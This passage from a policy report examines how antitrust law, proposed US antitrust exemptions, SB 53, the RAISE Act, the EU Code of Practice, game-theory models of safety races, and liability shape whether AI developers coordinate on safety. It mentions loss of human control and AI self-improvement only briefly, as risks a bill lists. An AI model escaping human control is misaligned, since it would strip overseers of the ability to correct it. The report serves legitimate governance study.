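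Existing protections don't remove the antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 and accepted comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). By August they had issued nothing on AI security. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but according to Just Security this often takes months, which would be too slow for a six-week delay.

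There is some evidence that these legal fears are sincere, though companies could exaggerate them to excuse a lack of cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which another developer uses the answers from their models to train its own. The members have a strong commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying their products, so they would have had little reason to invent an obstacle.

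### The exemption proposed in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would create an antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of models. The risks include theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these.

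Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated delay, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving other ends. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

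*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office that lists Google among the supporters, says that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal. But the bill's sentence ruling these out refers only to sharing information. For agreements to delay models, the main protection against abuse is the exclusive-purpose test, which could be hard to meet for a company that was behind schedule and would gain commercially from a joint delay.

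The exemption would make an agreement legal but wouldn't require anyone to keep it. It might still help indirectly, because courts generally won't enforce a contract that violates antitrust law. With an exemption, companies could agree on damages for cheating, which would make cheating less attractive and raise confidence that others would comply. But the bill would keep the notices to the Justice Department secret, so a developer outside the agreement might never learn that its rivals were holding back and would then have no reason to join them.

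Senators at one point secured a narrow version of the antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption by early December. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the industry's request for one a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One cited a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

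Just Security, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, replies that guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law. It cites cybersecurity, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 but Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption the next year. That precedent supports an exemption for sharing information better than one for joint delays, because companies can exchange warnings about hackers without supplying less. For delays, a reasonable compromise might be an exemption that expires after a few months unless the Justice Department renews it.

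### Legal minimums

If a law requires every developer to use a safeguard, no developer has to trust its rivals to do so voluntarily, and none needs an agreement that might violate antitrust law. The table summarises the main laws on frontier models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
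| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model | Similar to California's | Assess and reduce severe risks, and under the code proceed only if they are acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

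None of these sets a specific safety level that every model must reach. California lets each large developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and fines it for not following them. New York's legislature originally voted to ban releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

California's SB 53 can make a promise to match rivals more credible. If a developer included the promise in the framework it publishes under the law, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. But the developer could revise the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law, so the state may not be able to fine it for breaking a promise in its main policy. The maximum fine of $1 million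 is also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, and the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

The EU code is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is not. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. The code allows some comparisons with rivals' models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, requires strong protection against theft only for models that equal or surpass the best model anyone can download. Google DeepMind's provision is looser because it also allows weaker protection for models slightly better than public ones.

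The code also relaxes some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another. The other model must have met a safety standard, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A developer therefore can't use this provision to match a careless rival. But signatories set their own acceptable level of risk, and it is less clear whether they may consider rivals' models when setting it.

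Proposals in Congress would go further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on audits and transparency reports. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised version alongside two Senate proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December.

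These proposals would affect conditional deference differently. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would mainly help developers learn about each other. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer could then count on its rivals having to pass the same test, to the extent that it trusted the regulator. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could replace a private agreement to slow down. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long delay if companies expect to automate AI research before then.

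### When a weak minimum lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a legal minimum for safety can make a product less safe. In the paper's model, a general-purpose developer first invests in a system's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, then improves it further and sells it. Customers pay more for better performance and safety, and the two companies share the revenue.

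In the paper's main example, the companies have equal costs and share revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 25 points of safety (on a scale chosen here for convenience), so the product scores 50. Suppose the law then requires the specialist's finished product to score at least 40. The product already exceeds that minimum, but if the developer now contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 40 points to sell it. The developer loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work, so it is better off, and safety falls from 50 to 40.

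A minimum below about 38 would change nothing in this example, because the developer would lose too much revenue by contributing nothing. A minimum above 50 would raise safety, unless it was so high that the companies gave up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A weak minimum for both companies can also backfire, but one for the developer alone does not.

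Well-chosen legal minimums for both the developer and the specialist can leave everyone better off. If the law required 50 points of safety from the developer and 100 from the finished product, safety would double and each company's profit from safety would rise by a third. Without the law, each invests too little because it pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. The developer expects this, so it would break its promise too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the law makes possible a deal that the companies couldn't reach by trusting each other.

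These results assume that safety is a single quantity that both companies' work adds to, that customers pay for it, and that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the law. In reality, a specialist may be unable to make up for missing safety work, or may weaken an AI model's safeguards while adapting it. The two companies are also partners in a supply chain, whereas frontier developers are rivals and can't leave safety work on their own models to each other. The results are therefore a warning against regulating only the businesses that adapt AI, but they give little reason to expect rules for frontier developers to backfire.

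### Penalties for breaking a promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the short version of the repeated race. Before the race, two players can agree to play safely, and the agreement binds them only if both accept. A player that refuses can play unsafely without punishment. If a player accepts and then plays unsafely, the other player or an outside institution can slow it down.

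Punishment has to hurt the cheat much more than the player that imposes it. In the main simulations, safe players move 1 step per round and unsafe ones 1.5, and punishment reduces a cheat's speed to 0.5. A safe player that gives up 0.3 of its speed to punish a cheat continues at 0.7 and overtakes it. If punishing takes all of the safe player's speed, the cheat wins, and cheats survive in the simulated population.

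At moderate levels of risk, the most successful strategy is to offer to be safe, keep that promise if the other player accepts, punish cheats, and play unsafely against anyone who refuses. Refusing therefore brings no advantage. At high levels of risk, most players are safe without any agreement. At low levels, most refuse and play unsafely, which Han and colleagues again consider a good result because their model leaves out harm to the public.

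AI developers would struggle to find a punishment that is both quick and safe for the public. A company that punishes a cheat by loosening its own safeguards endangers the public, and one that sues may wait years for a judgment. An outside institution could do better. For instance, the standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could withdraw a developer's certification, which would work if customers cared about it. The model also assumes that players always notice cheating and that only two are competing. If there were a third developer, two that slowed each other down might lose to it.

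### Liability

Courts could also change the payoffs by making developers pay for the harm they cause. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) describes growing support for holding AI companies responsible even if they were not negligent, as many places do with the owner of a tiger that hurts someone. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

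The argument from marginal risk could weaken this threat, because each of several lax developers could say that an attack would have happened even without its model. But some courts might hold all of them liable, as Williams and colleagues' comparison with asbestos suggests.

The difference matters in the assurance game, where each developer gets 4 if both are strict and 0 if it is strict alone. The table shows what happens if a liable developer expects to pay damages worth 1 point.

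| Who is liable | Payoff for being lax if the rival is strict | Payoff for being lax if the rival is lax | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| A lax developer, unless its rival was lax too | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Every lax developer | 2 | 1 | 33% |

If every lax developer had to pay expected damages of more than 2 points, each would do best to be strict whatever its rival did. But if a developer could defend itself by showing that its rival was lax too, both could still end up lax however high the damages were, because neither would have to pay. The asbestos rule therefore removes a legal incentive to follow a careless rival.

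Liability is weakest against the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and the victims may not be alive to sue. Companies that fear lawsuits may also tell evaluators and rivals less about their mistakes. Kahn adds that strict liability could limit open-source development and push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

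### Small companies, foreign developers and open weights

Han and colleagues repeat a common objection to minimum standards, that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to compete and can leave a few big companies in control. A large developer can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over far more sales. To address this, California applies most of SB 53's duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

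But this exemption leaves a gap, because a small company can release a very capable model, and one lax developer may be enough to make others loosen their practices. A better rule might depend on what a model can do, and public money could help small companies pay for testing. Legal uncertainty can also favour large firms. Just Security argues that start-ups would benefit from an antitrust exemption because they have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

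Developers abroad leave another gap. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but they can't remove published weights from the internet. This matters less the further behind foreign developers are. Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, down from 12–18 months. A minimum that delayed American releases by six weeks would leave most of that lead intact, but a year-long pause would not.

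Foreign developers' progress also depends partly on what the leading companies release. A White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3. Just Security suggests that American companies could slow such distillation by initially offering new models only to trusted customers. But if several companies have comparable models, a foreign developer needs access to only one of them, so a careful company would achieve little by restricting its own model alone. In this case, competition from abroad is a reason for American developers to match each other's restrictions.

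The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Restrictions on closed models may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, but defenders can use that time. Anthropic gave a small group of partners early access to its Mythos model, which they used to strengthen their defences before similar abilities became widely available.
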